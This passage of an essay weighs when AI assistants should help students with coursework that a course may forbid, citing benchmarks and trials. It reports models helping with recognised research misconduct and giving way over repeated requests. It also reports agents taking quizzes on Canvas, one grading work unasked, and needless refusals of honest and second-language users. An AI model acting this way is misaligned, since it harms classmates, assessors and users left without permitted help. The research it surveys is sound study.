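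| Requests that would break a rule | Repair for everyone | Refuse everyone | Explain only | Ask, all answers correct | Ask, many answers wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 in 100 | 15 | 95 | 38 | 10 | 27 |
| 40 in 100 | 120 | 60 | 24 | 10 | 76 |
| 95 in 100 | 285 | 5 | 2 | 10 | 153 |

If people answer correctly, asking the question helps most in the middle row, where the harm is 10, compared with 60 if the assistant refuses everyone. It helps little in the top row, because the assistant has to bother 100 people to catch five. It is pointless in the bottom row, because the student has already said that the course forbids the repair.

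Wrong answers remove most of the benefit of asking. In the middle row, asking now does more harm (76) than refusing everyone (60). If only 30% of the rule-breakers said yes, asking would do slightly less harm (52) than refusing. Explaining the bug does less harm than either (24) because it doesn't depend on anyone's honesty.

The assistant can't tell a lie from an honest mistake. Some students will lie to get the repair, and others don't know the rule, as the surveys of perceived rules found. The *Gen AI Survey 2026* (2026) from HEPI, a British higher education think tank, also reports that students still feel uncertain about what is acceptable and worry about false accusations of cheating. A worried student may say no to be safe and lose help that her course allows.

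An assistant can reduce honest mistakes by wording its question carefully. If it asks "Are you allowed to use AI?", a student may answer from a general impression of her university. If it asks about the course that marks the work, she is more likely to check the right document. Asking "What does the syllabus say about code?" is better still. A student can still lie in reply, but she has to make up a rule instead of just typing "yes".

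OpenAI's 2025 rules bar its models from asking about a user's purpose to decide whether to refuse, but the models may still ask whether the student wants an explanation or a fix. A student who isn't allowed the fix can then choose the explanation without having to admit anything.

### When the student pastes in the rule

A careful student might paste in the whole AI policy, and then the assistant only has to apply it correctly.

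*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can tell which rules apply, using 1,000 invented conversations between users and chatbots in ten areas, including academic integrity. Each conversation came with written policies, and the model had to list every rule that the conversation broke. GPT-5.5 found exactly the right rules in 54.0% of cases in the easiest set, where each rule stood alone. Its score fell to 35.3% when some rules had exceptions or applied only under certain conditions, and to 12.9% when the policy used made-up concepts that the model had to learn on the spot.

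This test is much harder than applying a course policy on AI, which may be three sentences long. Even the easiest policies in the test had about 16 rules, each conversation contained violations of five or six of them on average, and a single mistake counted as a failure. But models would probably make the same kinds of mistake with a course policy. They often matched a keyword without checking who had said it or whether the rule covered the case. They also applied exceptions too readily, because one phrase resembled the condition for the exception.

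Suppose the host lecturer's policy reads, "You may not submit AI-written code, except in the optional exercises, where you must label it." A model that gives too much weight to "except" and "label it" might write the repair for Assignment 3, which isn't optional, and add a comment labelling the code as AI-written. A student who submitted it would break the rule despite trying to follow it.

Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 did better on rules with exceptions when it judged one rule at a time and was given the relevant parts of the policy. Exact matches rose from 35.3% to 51.5%. A student asking about code may therefore get a better answer by pasting the handbook's paragraph on code than the whole handbook.

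### Tests on research misconduct

An assistant that knows the rule may still help a user break it. Most of the evidence on this comes from requests about scientific research, where the rules are much more uniform than in coursework.

For *SciIntBench*, Meguimtsop, Pacheco and Acuna (2026) wrote 270 research scenarios on matters such as invented data, plagiarism, authorship and peer review. Each scenario has five versions. Four ask for help with misconduct, from very openly to very indirectly, and the fifth is a legitimate request about the same situation. They gave the resulting 1,350 prompts to 16 models released between 2024 and 2026. Another model judged whether each answer was a refusal, and it agreed closely with human judges on a sample of 1,000.

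A follow-up, *Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests* (Meguimtsop and Acuna, 2026), used the same prompts to test whether eight models could recognise misconduct. It asked each model whether fulfilling the request would involve misconduct, without having the model carry it out.

| How openly the request involves misconduct | Refused (16 models) | Recognised as misconduct (8 models) |
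|---|---|---|
| Most openly | 79.4% | 98% |
| Openly | 55.5% | 98% |
| Indirectly | 45.4% | 83% |
| Most indirectly | 28.3% | 91% |

The 16 models refused 28.3% of the most indirect requests. The eight models refused only slightly more, 33%, although they recognised 91% as misconduct when asked. So only a small part of the failures can be explained by the model not understanding what the user was up to, which is the usual explanation for a bad answer.

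Claude Sonnet 4.6 helped with 5.9% of all the requests it had recognised as misconduct, while GPT-4o helped with 72.5% of those it had recognised. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and Meguimtsop and colleagues found that newer models mostly refuse more often than older ones from the same company, so we can learn little about the best current models from the average across models.

Meguimtsop and Acuna asked the models the two questions in separate conversations. A model that can spot misconduct when asked about it may not be checking for it while it tidies up a methods section. A proofreader concentrating on commas can likewise miss a false claim that she would have caught if asked whether the paragraph was true.

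### Why a model shouldn't refuse everything it suspects

The eight models also classified about one in four of the legitimate requests as misconduct, which is a reason not to have models simply act on their own classifications.

Suppose 50 out of 1,000 requests involve misconduct. A model that recognises 92% of them, the average across all four levels, flags 46. It also flags a quarter of the 950 legitimate requests, or about 238. Only 16% of the flagged requests are misconduct, well below the 25% threshold, so a model that refused them all would do more harm than one that helped everyone. If 100 of the 1,000 requests involved misconduct, the share would be 29%, and refusing the flagged requests would do slightly less harm than helping everyone.

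The one-in-four figure is probably too high for everyday use, because the legitimate requests in the test are deliberately ambiguous and come from the same scenarios as the bad ones. When the models simply had to respond to the legitimate requests, they refused only 2%. Some of the gap between recognising bad requests and refusing them may therefore be sensible, since a model should need more than suspicion to refuse.

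An instruction to the model can narrow the gap with only a modest increase in refusals of legitimate requests. Meguimtsop and Acuna told the models to state, before answering, whether the request would further misconduct. Refusals of misconduct requests rose from 58% to 87%, and refusals of legitimate ones from 2% to 6%. A list of ten principles of responsible research worked almost as well (86% and 4%). If *H* is still three times *R*, a model with the first instruction's refusal rates does better than one that helps everyone, as long as more than about 2% of requests involve misconduct.

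A university could write a similar instruction into its student assistant, but it would need ten principles that hold in every course. Researchers everywhere agree that nobody may invent data, but the creative writing teacher and the business teacher at the same university disagree on whether students may use AI at all.

### Repeated requests and better refusals

The preprint server arXiv, where scientists post papers before review, has struggled to handle a large number of submissions. Paul Ginsparg, who founded arXiv, and Alexander Alemi, an Anthropic researcher acting in a personal capacity, set up a test of how readily 13 models would help with fraudulent or worthless papers. The requests fell into five classes, from naive curiosity to deliberate fraud, and a model graded the answers. Scientific American's *Hey ChatGPT, write me a fictional paper* describes the results.

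GPT-5 refused or redirected every request when the user asked only once. In longer exchanges, all 13 models eventually helped with some of the requests, by complying or giving information the user could act on. Claude models resisted best, while Grok and early GPT models did worst. An Anthropic employee helped start the project and Anthropic's Claude Code did most of the design, so readers might want someone else to repeat the ranking. The drop in resistance from single requests to longer conversations is harder to dismiss, because it reflects badly on every company, including Anthropic.

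Students usually exchange several messages with an assistant, so it can end up doing their work without deciding to. If it explains the timetable bug, then shows a line as an example, then shows the next line, it may have written the whole repair by the sixth message.

All of these tests mainly count refusals. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *EduGuardBench*, also graded how good the refusals were. They gave 14 models the role of a teacher and 801 requests from imaginary students, some of them for ghostwriting, invented data or help during an exam. They sorted refusals into three grades:

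- A flimsy refusal is apologetic or leaves a loophole, and the student can easily get past it.
- A standard refusal is clear but explains little beyond the model's own safety rules.
- An educational refusal is firm and explains the real risks or principles involved.

Claude 3.7 gave educational refusals far more often than DeepSeek-V3 (64.5% against 14.5%), and models that often gave such refusals were also harder to misuse. The models complied with bad requests most often when these involved academic misconduct. All 14 models date from 2025 or earlier. Jiang and colleagues also designed the teacher roles to make bad requests look justified, so their figures don't measure how models respond to ordinary homework requests.

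In a standard refusal, the assistant would tell the exchange student in the custom version that it can't help with academic dishonesty. In an educational refusal, it would mention the lecturer's ban and explain why the function puts 00:10 before 23:50. The student would learn from the explanation and could still finish the program that night.

### Schoolwork without a school's rules

*EduZone* (Park, Han and colleagues, 2026) is a more recent test, and the closest to everyday coursework. It gave ten models 2,639 scenarios built around school subjects, with requests from both students and teachers. It groups the answers into refusals, safe help, risky help with a warning, and risky help without one. "Safe help" includes responding to a request for a finished essay by helping to plan it, which is usually what a good tutor would do.

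The models handled student misconduct less well than conventional dangers such as harmful content, and they did worse in conversations than with single requests. Existing safety filters also worked less well on the risks specific to education. Park and colleagues point out that writing an essay may be harmless in itself but becomes a problem when a student can submit it as her own. A filter that looks for dangerous content would not flag an essay on the revolutions of 1848.

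In this test, the researchers had a model write each student's request with a hidden bad aim, such as cheating, and then checked whether the tested model served that aim. The test doesn't consider any school's policy. If the same request came from a pupil whose teacher allowed AI drafts, an answer that counts as "risky" here would be what the teacher wanted.

A low refusal rate is therefore harder to interpret for coursework than for research fraud. Almost nobody defends an assistant that invents clinical data, but someone who thinks assistants should defer to users would expect one to write an essay for an adult who asks, and would count a refusal as a failure.

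### The same request from two universities

Researchers could test whether an assistant can follow local rules by sending it the same coursework request many times and changing only the country or institution. There seems to be no published test of this kind.

Two studies come close to testing this. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) tested small models on harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones, with and without an opening that mentioned a supreme court. In French, Llama 3.1 8B refused 15% of the prompts about violence without the opening and 40% with it. Its refusals of prompts about illegal acts rose from 35% to 62%. Qwen 3 hardly refused anything either way. The court hadn't forbidden anything, so the extra refusals came from the mention of an institution, not from a rule it had set. An assistant might likewise become more cautious when a user says "I'm at Harvard",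 without knowing anything about Harvard's courses.

*Need or Reputation?* (2026) had models choose which of two people of different nationalities should get something a researcher controls, such as a paywalled article or an unpublished dataset. Claude chose the person from the Global South 80.5% of the time. It declined to choose in 3.3% of its answers, usually because it considered a choice based on nationality discriminatory. How often it declined also depended on the order in which the question mentioned the two people, which is irrelevant to the choice. It declined 5.7% of the time when the person from the Global North came first and 1.0% when the order was reversed.

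A proper test for coursework would vary at least two things separately. Researchers could first paste in the timetable function and say that the student is in Toronto or in Seoul, without mentioning a policy. If the answers differed, the model would be acting on a stereotype, since neither Harrington's Canadian university nor the Korean one had a general rule to follow. Researchers could then keep the city fixed and add a sentence saying that the course allows or forbids AI-written code, which should change the answer. A model that passed both parts would ignore the student's location and follow the lecturer, as institution deference requires. A model that fixed the function every time would seem to be following user deference.

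### Whose norms fill the gap

When nobody states a rule, the model relies on what it learned in training. The best-known study of those defaults is "Cultural bias and cultural alignment of large language models" (2024), by Yan Tao, Olga Viberg and colleagues. They gave five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, questions from large international surveys of values and compared the answers with those of people in over a hundred countries and territories. All five models' answers were closest to those of people in English-speaking and Protestant European countries.

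Those models are now old, and the questions covered topics such as religion, trust and national pride, not homework. A model could answer questions about religion like a Swede and still accept AI-written functions as readily as a Korean student.

Newer results don't suggest one simple bias. Claude's preference for researchers from the Global South would be surprising in a model that simply favoured the West. Jiang and colleagues found that Chinese models tended either to go along with a bad request or to refuse it with an explanation, while Western models gave more answers in between. They suggest that this may reflect different ideas about safety, but with only 14 models from a handful of companies, it could as easily reflect how those companies trained them.

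Language may matter as well as country. In *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More*, mentioning a supreme court strongly affected the model Apertus in French but had a much weaker effect in German. If the same is true of coursework requests, an exchange student in Switzerland might get different help with the same function depending on the language she asked in.

The tests also have cultural defaults. Meguimtsop and colleagues took their norms from American, European and international codes of research ethics, and Park and colleagues took their school topics from American curriculum standards. This hardly matters for invented data, but it could matter for homework, because a benchmark that treats every finished essay as misconduct would reward companies for training one country's classroom rules into a model used worldwide.

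Tao and colleagues also tried to remedy this by telling the models to answer as a person from a particular country would. For the three newest models, this brought the answers closer to local values in 71% to 81% of countries and territories. That is useful to someone writing a survey, but the exchange student needs to know her lecturer's rule, which she can't learn from the average opinion in her home country.

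## Who is harmed by the help, and does refusing protect them?

A student who hands in a program that AI wrote may learn less from the assignment. She may also take a prize from a classmate, or mislead an employer who reads her grade as proof that she can program. But if the assistant refuses to write programs for students, it will also turn away some who had permission to use AI.

Different answers to the question of whose rules to follow rely on different harms. The learner's loss falls on the person who asked for help, so those who favor deferring to users can accept it, at least for adults. The harm to classmates supports following the assessor, who sets the terms on which students compete. The harm to people who rely on a grade also supports following the assessor, and it is the best argument for a worldwide ban on deceiving them, since an employer may be in another country. A legal pluralist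 must consider all of these harms, because Donaldson and Dunfee let a group follow its own norm only if outsiders suffer no serious harm. The harm to honest users whom an assistant turns away is the main reason to trust what users say.

### What the learner loses

The best-known experiment took place at a large high school in Turkey in autumn 2023 (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024, *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*). The researchers divided nearly a thousand mathematics students into three groups. One practised with textbooks and notes. Another had GPT Base, a chatbot much like ChatGPT that ran on GPT-4. The third had GPT Tutor, which followed hidden instructions from teachers to give hints instead of answers. Each of the four 90-minute sessions had a lesson, a practice period and then an exam without laptops, books or notes, and both the practice and the exam counted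 towards students' grades (Dolan, 2026, *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*).

During practice, students with GPT Base scored 48% higher than those with textbooks, and students with GPT Tutor scored 127% higher. On the exam, the GPT Base group scored 17% lower than the textbook group, while the GPT Tutor group did about as well as the textbook group. The GPT Base students still felt they had learned as much as anyone else.

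Most students using GPT Base had asked for the answer, and it was right only 51% of the time. The researchers had given GPT Tutor the correct solutions, so it was more accurate, and it also gave hints instead of answers. The experiment therefore can't separate the benefit of hints from the benefit of accuracy. Current models also rarely make mistakes in school mathematics.

In the second and better-controlled experiment in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026), 585 American adults worked on fractions for about 15 minutes, some of them with a GPT-5 assistant. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning. People who had used it solved 71% of the last three problems, compared with 77% for people who had never had it. Wrong answers from the assistant can't explain the difference, because the researchers had given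 it the solution to every problem.

Most of the loss was among the 61% who said they had mainly asked for answers. They solved 65% of the last problems, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%. People chose how to use the assistant, so the hint-seekers may have already been more motivated, though the groups had done about equally well on a pretest. Nobody's pay depended on getting the fractions right, so participants had less reason to persist than a student with an upcoming exam.

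Another recent trial, reported in Contractor and Reyes's *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), found a gain. In it, 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in the United States spent up to 35 minutes learning about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and writing an essay on it. Students allowed to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on a test taken without AI immediately afterwards, and 3.9 points higher a week later. The later gain is small enough to be due to chance.

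Access to AI may also have tempted some students to cheat on the first test. In the group allowed to use AI while studying, the share who admitted breaking the test's rules was almost ten percentage points higher. Excluding the students who admitted it cuts the immediate gain by nearly half. No one broke the rules on the test a week later.

The Turkish and American results conflict less than they seem to, because the students used AI differently. At Middlebury, 61% of those who used AI had it explain things, 27% had it both explain and write, and only 9% had it just do the work. That 9% is a handful of students, but graders rated their AI-assisted essays 1.5 standard deviations above those of students without AI. A week later, when they wrote without AI, their essays were no better than anyone else's.

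*Does AI Help or Hurt Learning?* (Franco, Irmert and Isaksson, 2026) found that access to AI did not change average exam results, but that students who pasted more practice questions into the chatbot did worse.

Most of these experiments lasted between 15 minutes and a week. *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) followed 26,811 pupils in a county in central China for up to 30 months. After pupils started using AI, their homework scores rose by 18% and they finished each assignment in 45 minutes instead of 64. Within six months, their scores in monthly closed-book exams had fallen by 20%. Their scores eventually fell by 18% in university entrance exams and 24% in high school entrance exams. The losses were concentrated among the 81% of AI users who finished their homework implausibly fast. AI users who spent as long on their homework as non-users got about the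 same exam scores as them.

The pupils chose when to start using AI, so this wasn't an experiment. The World Bank's *A Warning Shot for Human Capital* calls the effect extraordinarily large and notes that something else, such as a parent leaving to work in another region, could have both pushed a child towards AI and lowered her marks. It says this probably explains only a small part of the fall. China's blocks on photo answers during the entrance exam could not have prevented the loss, because it came from homework in the months before.

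Averages across studies are less informative. Contractor and Reyes pooled 14 other studies and found an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations, but many of those studies tested specially designed tutors. A more famous analysis combined 51 studies and reported large benefits from ChatGPT, but according to Futurism's *Lesson Unlearned*, its publisher retracted it over discrepancies that undermined confidence in the results.

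An assistant can influence how people use it. Contractor and Reyes found six experiments that steered randomly chosen learners away from simply taking answers, for example by withholding solutions or requiring notes. Those learners did better on later tests in four of the experiments, and steering made no clear difference in the other two.

These results are a good reason to explain the timetable bug before writing any code, especially for a teenager. But they have little to do with cheating, because a student whose lecturer allows AI-written code misses the same practice as one whose lecturer forbids it. An assistant that refused to write code because of the lost practice would have to refuse both students, which would be paternalistic if they are adults.

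### Classmates and people who trust the grade

Suppose five students each write an essay, and the two with the best marks win a scholarship. Suppose also that AI help adds 12 marks to any essay. The table shows the students' marks in four situations.

| Student | Nobody uses AI | Everyone may use it and does | Only Farah uses it | Everyone except Ines uses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 70 | 82 | 70 | 70 |
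| Tom | 65 | 77 | 65 | 77 |
| Farah | 60 | 72 | 72 | 72 |
| Jakub | 55 | 67 | 55 | 67 |
| Ruth | 50 | 62 | 50 | 62 |
| Winners | Ines, Tom | Ines, Tom | Farah, Ines | Tom, Farah |

When everyone may use AI, all the marks go up and the same two students win. If only Farah uses it, against the rules, she comes first and Tom loses his scholarship, even though his essay is as good as before. The same help is unfair in the second case because Tom kept to a limit that Farah ignored.

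In practice, AI helps some students more than others. It may add 20 marks to Ruth's essay and two to Ines's, and some students can pay for a better model. But if the lecturer has allowed AI and everyone can get it, a student who loses out has no complaint against the classmates who used it.

The scholarship committee might still object if AI raised all five essays to 80. Nobody would have an unfair advantage, but the committee could no longer tell from the marks who can write. The Middlebury students who had AI do the work are a small example, since a reader who saw only their first essays would have badly overestimated them. A rule that is fair to classmates can therefore produce grades that mislead an employer, unless the employer knows the work was done with AI.

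*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) found signs of this on a much larger scale. It used data from ALEKS, an online mathematics platform that more than 400 American colleges use to place new students in courses. Several of the researchers work for its owner, McGraw Hill. The study compared word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot, with graph problems, which they have to solve by moving things on the screen.

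In about the three years after ChatGPT came out, the odds of a correct answer to a word problem, relative to graph problems, fell by about 25% in supervised tests and rose by about 85% in unsupervised ones. If students had previously got 80% of word problems right, that would mean about 75% with supervision and 88% without. The true fall in the odds in supervised tests could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 44%. FutureEd's *Math Students May Learn Less Using AI* reports a drop from about 80% to 60% correct, which would be a much bigger fall in the odds than the researchers estimated.

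The researchers couldn't see what else was on students' screens, but it is hard to think of another cause that would affect only word problems and reverse direction when someone is watching. A college that trusts an inflated score from an unsupervised test may put the student in an algebra course she can't follow, which would harm her too.

### When many students ignore a rule

The share of students who use AI against the rules is hard to measure, partly because many students don't know the rules. Rismanchian and colleagues cite two surveys, from 2024 and 2025, that used methods designed to get honest answers about embarrassing behaviour. Between 20% and 34% of college students said they had used AI to cheat, but it isn't clear whether they had done so once or every week. Large surveys that ask high-school students directly have found little change in cheating since before ChatGPT.

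Students' behaviour has changed more than those direct answers suggest. On ALEKS, the time students spent on word problems in ordinary coursework fell relative to graph problems, by 27% for college students and 31% for high-school students. Some of their teachers may have allowed AI, so these figures don't measure cheating either.

"Everyone does it" is usually false if the surveys of college students are roughly right, since most students say they have never done it. But it may be true of a particular class. In the last column of the table, four of the five students break the rule, and Ines drops from first to third. She loses more than Tom did when Farah was the only one cheating. As more people ignore a ban, they gain less over one another, and the few who still follow it are worse off.

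A lecturer who finds out that most of the class ignores a ban should therefore either enforce it or drop it, because an unenforced ban harms only the students who obey it. If the lecturer dropped it and Ines then used AI too, she would be back in first place. An assistant can't enforce or drop the ban for the lecturer. If it writes the forbidden code for anyone who asks, because most of the class already ignores the ban, it makes things worse for students like Ines who don't know that the ban is ignored or think it still applies.

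### Does the student just open another tab?

A refusal protects Ines only if it stops some of her classmates. In *A Tool-Invariant Framework for Teaching and Assessing Computational Methods* (2026), a physicist reports that a tutor they built for a course of about fifteen students worked very well for those who wanted to understand the material. It was useless for those who wanted answers, because an unrestricted model was "two browser tabs away".

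*Guardrails or Roadblocks?* (Eastwood, Denny and colleagues, 2026) measured how often students switch to another chatbot. In autumn 2025, 132 students on an introductory programming course were each given one of four AI tutors, none of which would write a complete solution. Twenty students (15%) said they had also used another chatbot. The share was 23% for a tutor that could see the student's code but would only ask questions about it, and between 9% and 15% for the other three, though these differences could be due to chance. Most of those who switched said the tutor hadn't given them enough help, and some said it went in circles.

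The 15% is probably too low for ordinary coursework. The students were earning a little extra credit on three short tasks, and nearly all finished all three, so few would have been desperate. The researchers also left out students who never used the tutor, some of whom may have gone straight to ChatGPT. Still, most of the students put up with a tutor that withheld the answer, even though a less strict one was easy to find.

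How the tutor withheld the solution seems to have mattered. Of the two tutors that could see the student's code, the one that gave short, direct explanations scored 4.3 out of 5 for helping students finish their tasks, and the one that only asked questions scored 3.5. An assistant that tells the exchange student exactly why 00:10 comes before 23:50, and leaves them only the typing, will probably lose fewer students than one that replies, "What do you think happens at midnight?"

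Most of this evidence comes from tools that a teacher or researcher chose. Bastani's students practised in class with the chatbot they had been given, so withholding answers could protect their learning. At home, they could have ignored its hints and got the answers from another chatbot. If one company's assistant refuses and the others don't, many determined students will switch, so the company should require stronger evidence of cheating before it refuses. A refusal probably does more for undecided students, because even a little extra effort may be enough to deter them from cheating.

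### Agents that take the course

Some students no longer need to copy anything, because agents can do the coursework for them. An agent is an assistant that can operate a web browser by itself, including on websites such as Canvas, which many colleges use to run their courses. CVC's *Safeguarding Academic Integrity in the Age of Agentic AI* (2025), written for California's community colleges, warns that agents can log in to Canvas with a student's password, complete quizzes and discussions, and pass for an ordinary browser. The University of Missouri System's *AI Agents* describes a demonstration in which OpenAI's agent checked the to-do list, took a quiz and wrote a short assignment. In another reported case, a browser called Comet started grading students' work without being asked.

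Companies also sell agents that do students' homework. 404 Media's *What's the Point of School When AI Can Do Your Homework?* discusses one called Einstein, and The Korea Daily's *AI cheating agent* (2026) covers another app that completes and submits college homework. According to Sina's *智能体成“逃课神器”？* (2026), which relays a New York Times article, some American students hand entire online courses to an agent and spend the time on their phones or playing games. None of these reports covers how common this is.

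One of the best arguments for deferring to the user is that only the student deceives the assessor, by signing the statement that the work is hers. Agents weaken this argument because an agent that fills in the quiz may also tick the box under that statement. They also weaken the argument that an assistant can't know the rules. An agent inside Canvas can see the course name and the assignment sheet, and often the syllabus, so it has far better grounds to refuse than a chatbot that sees only a single code function.

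Refusing to work on any course website would be too broad, though. A lecturer may want an agent to update forty deadlines, and a student who can't use a mouse may need one to get to the quiz.

Blackboard, which sells a course website that competes with Canvas, admits in *Responding to the Threat of AI Agents in Pedagogy* (2026) that companies like it can't, working alone, identify or block AI agents. In October 2025, the Modern Language Association, an American body for language and literature scholars, asked educators, lawmakers and these companies to cooperate so that colleges could block agents.

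Companies that make agents could help without refusing any requests by having each agent identify itself to websites. A college could then let agents open lecture notes but block them from quizzes. This would apply the college's rules without requiring the agent to guess them, but a firm that sells agents for cheating would have no reason to make them identify themselves.

### How far assessment has moved

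Colleges can themselves also protect classmates and employers by changing how they test students. In August 2026, a committee at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology concluded that AI can complete almost all of the institute's written assignments for undergraduates. The committee wants lecturers to be able to change their courses quickly, without "multi-committee, year-long review processes" (Spitalniak, 2026, *AI can complete ‘almost’ all written assignments for MIT undergrads, report says*).

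Some lecturers have already moved their tests to settings where AI is harder to use. The physicist with the tutor now ends the course with a one-on-one conversation in which each student defends their own work, and Emily DeJeu at Carnegie Mellon gives quizzes in a locked browser. But interviewing fifteen students takes a day or two, while interviewing 600 would take several weeks of full-time work.

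There seems to be no good count of how many courses have made such changes by late 2026. According to the ALEKS data, colleges were still giving some placement tests without supervision in 2025, three years after ChatGPT appeared, even though those tests decide which courses a student may take. Fully online courses have the most left to change, because their students may live hundreds of miles from an exam room. Monitoring those students through software also raises legal problems. According to *MIT report says AI can complete almost any undergraduate assignment it sets* (Constantin, 2026), the European Union's AI Act classes exam-monitoring software as high-risk, so it must meet stricter requirements.

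Whether an assistant will do a student's work matters for essays, take-home tests and online courses, but much less when the whole grade comes from a supervised exam. A student who had AI do her homework has no advantage in that exam, and will probably do worse than classmates who practised.

Supervised exams don't give a student back the practice she missed by having an AI do her homework. As those exams count for more of the grade, an assistant's refusal to do homework protects classmates and employers less, and mostly protects the learner from her own choices. That is the weakest reason to refuse an adult, but it may be the strongest reason to refuse a thirteen-year-old in Strömberg's county, because the exam that shows what she hasn't learned comes too late to help her.

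### Who pays for suspicion

Suspicion harms some honest people more than others. In 2023, Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven AI detectors on 91 essays that non-native speakers had written for an English test. On average, the detectors labelled 61% of the essays AI-written. Those detectors are now obsolete, though many people still cite the figure.

The best detectors have improved a lot. Contractor and Reyes cite a 2025 evaluation in which a detector called Pangram made almost no mistakes in either direction, even with text that students could have disguised using "humanizer" software. In their own experiment, though, Pangram flagged 6.6% of the text by proctored students who weren't allowed to use AI. Some of those students may have cheated, and others may have been flagged wrongly, perhaps because they write like a chatbot. The figure covers all the students together, so we can't tell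 from it whether second-language writers are still worse off.

A more accurate detector wouldn't have helped the Carnegie Mellon student who used DeepL, because the flag on his assignment was correct. People writing in a second language benefit most from this kind of help, so they are more likely to be caught by an accurate detector. Digital Journal's *Grappling with 'homework scams,' US universities shun AI detectors* (2026) reports that American universities are turning away from detectors altogether.

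An assistant can make the same mistake before anything reaches a detector. A request to "rewrite this so it sounds natural" may come from a student disguising an AI-written essay, or from a Vietnamese engineer who wrote every sentence herself but keeps losing marks for misusing "a" and "the". If the assistant refuses, the engineer may lose the only proofreader she can afford, while a fluent writer would lose an hour. Nobody seems to have measured how often assistants wrongly refuse second-language or disabled students. But a needless refusal does more harm to people with fewer alternatives, which is a reason to refuse them less readily.

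Asking users whether they have permission can also pressure disabled users to reveal their disability. A dyslexic student may have a formal arrangement that lets her dictate an essay and have software tidy it up, even though her class bans such help. To explain why the ban doesn't apply to her, she might have to tell a software company about her dyslexia. The assistant should accept "yes, I'm allowed" without asking for the reason, even though a student with no such arrangement can type the same words.

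Moving assessment into supervised rooms shifts some of this harm to other students. A handwritten exam protects Ines from Farah, but it is hard on a student whose hands shake, and on one who needs twice as long to read a question in English. Universities can provide extra time or a computer, but students have to apply for these in advance and often need medical evidence.

More help is not always kinder. Sina Rismanchian, who led the ALEKS study, is himself an international student and used ChatGPT for several months to polish the English in his papers. "I realized that I cannot write anymore," he told Jill Barshay of The Hechinger Report, whose column FutureEd republished. He stopped using ChatGPT for writing but still uses it to code.

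The exchange student may be in a similar position, since they are probably reading the assignment in a second language. An assistant that won't fix the bug can still explain it in the student's first language, which helps with a difficulty most of the class doesn't have.
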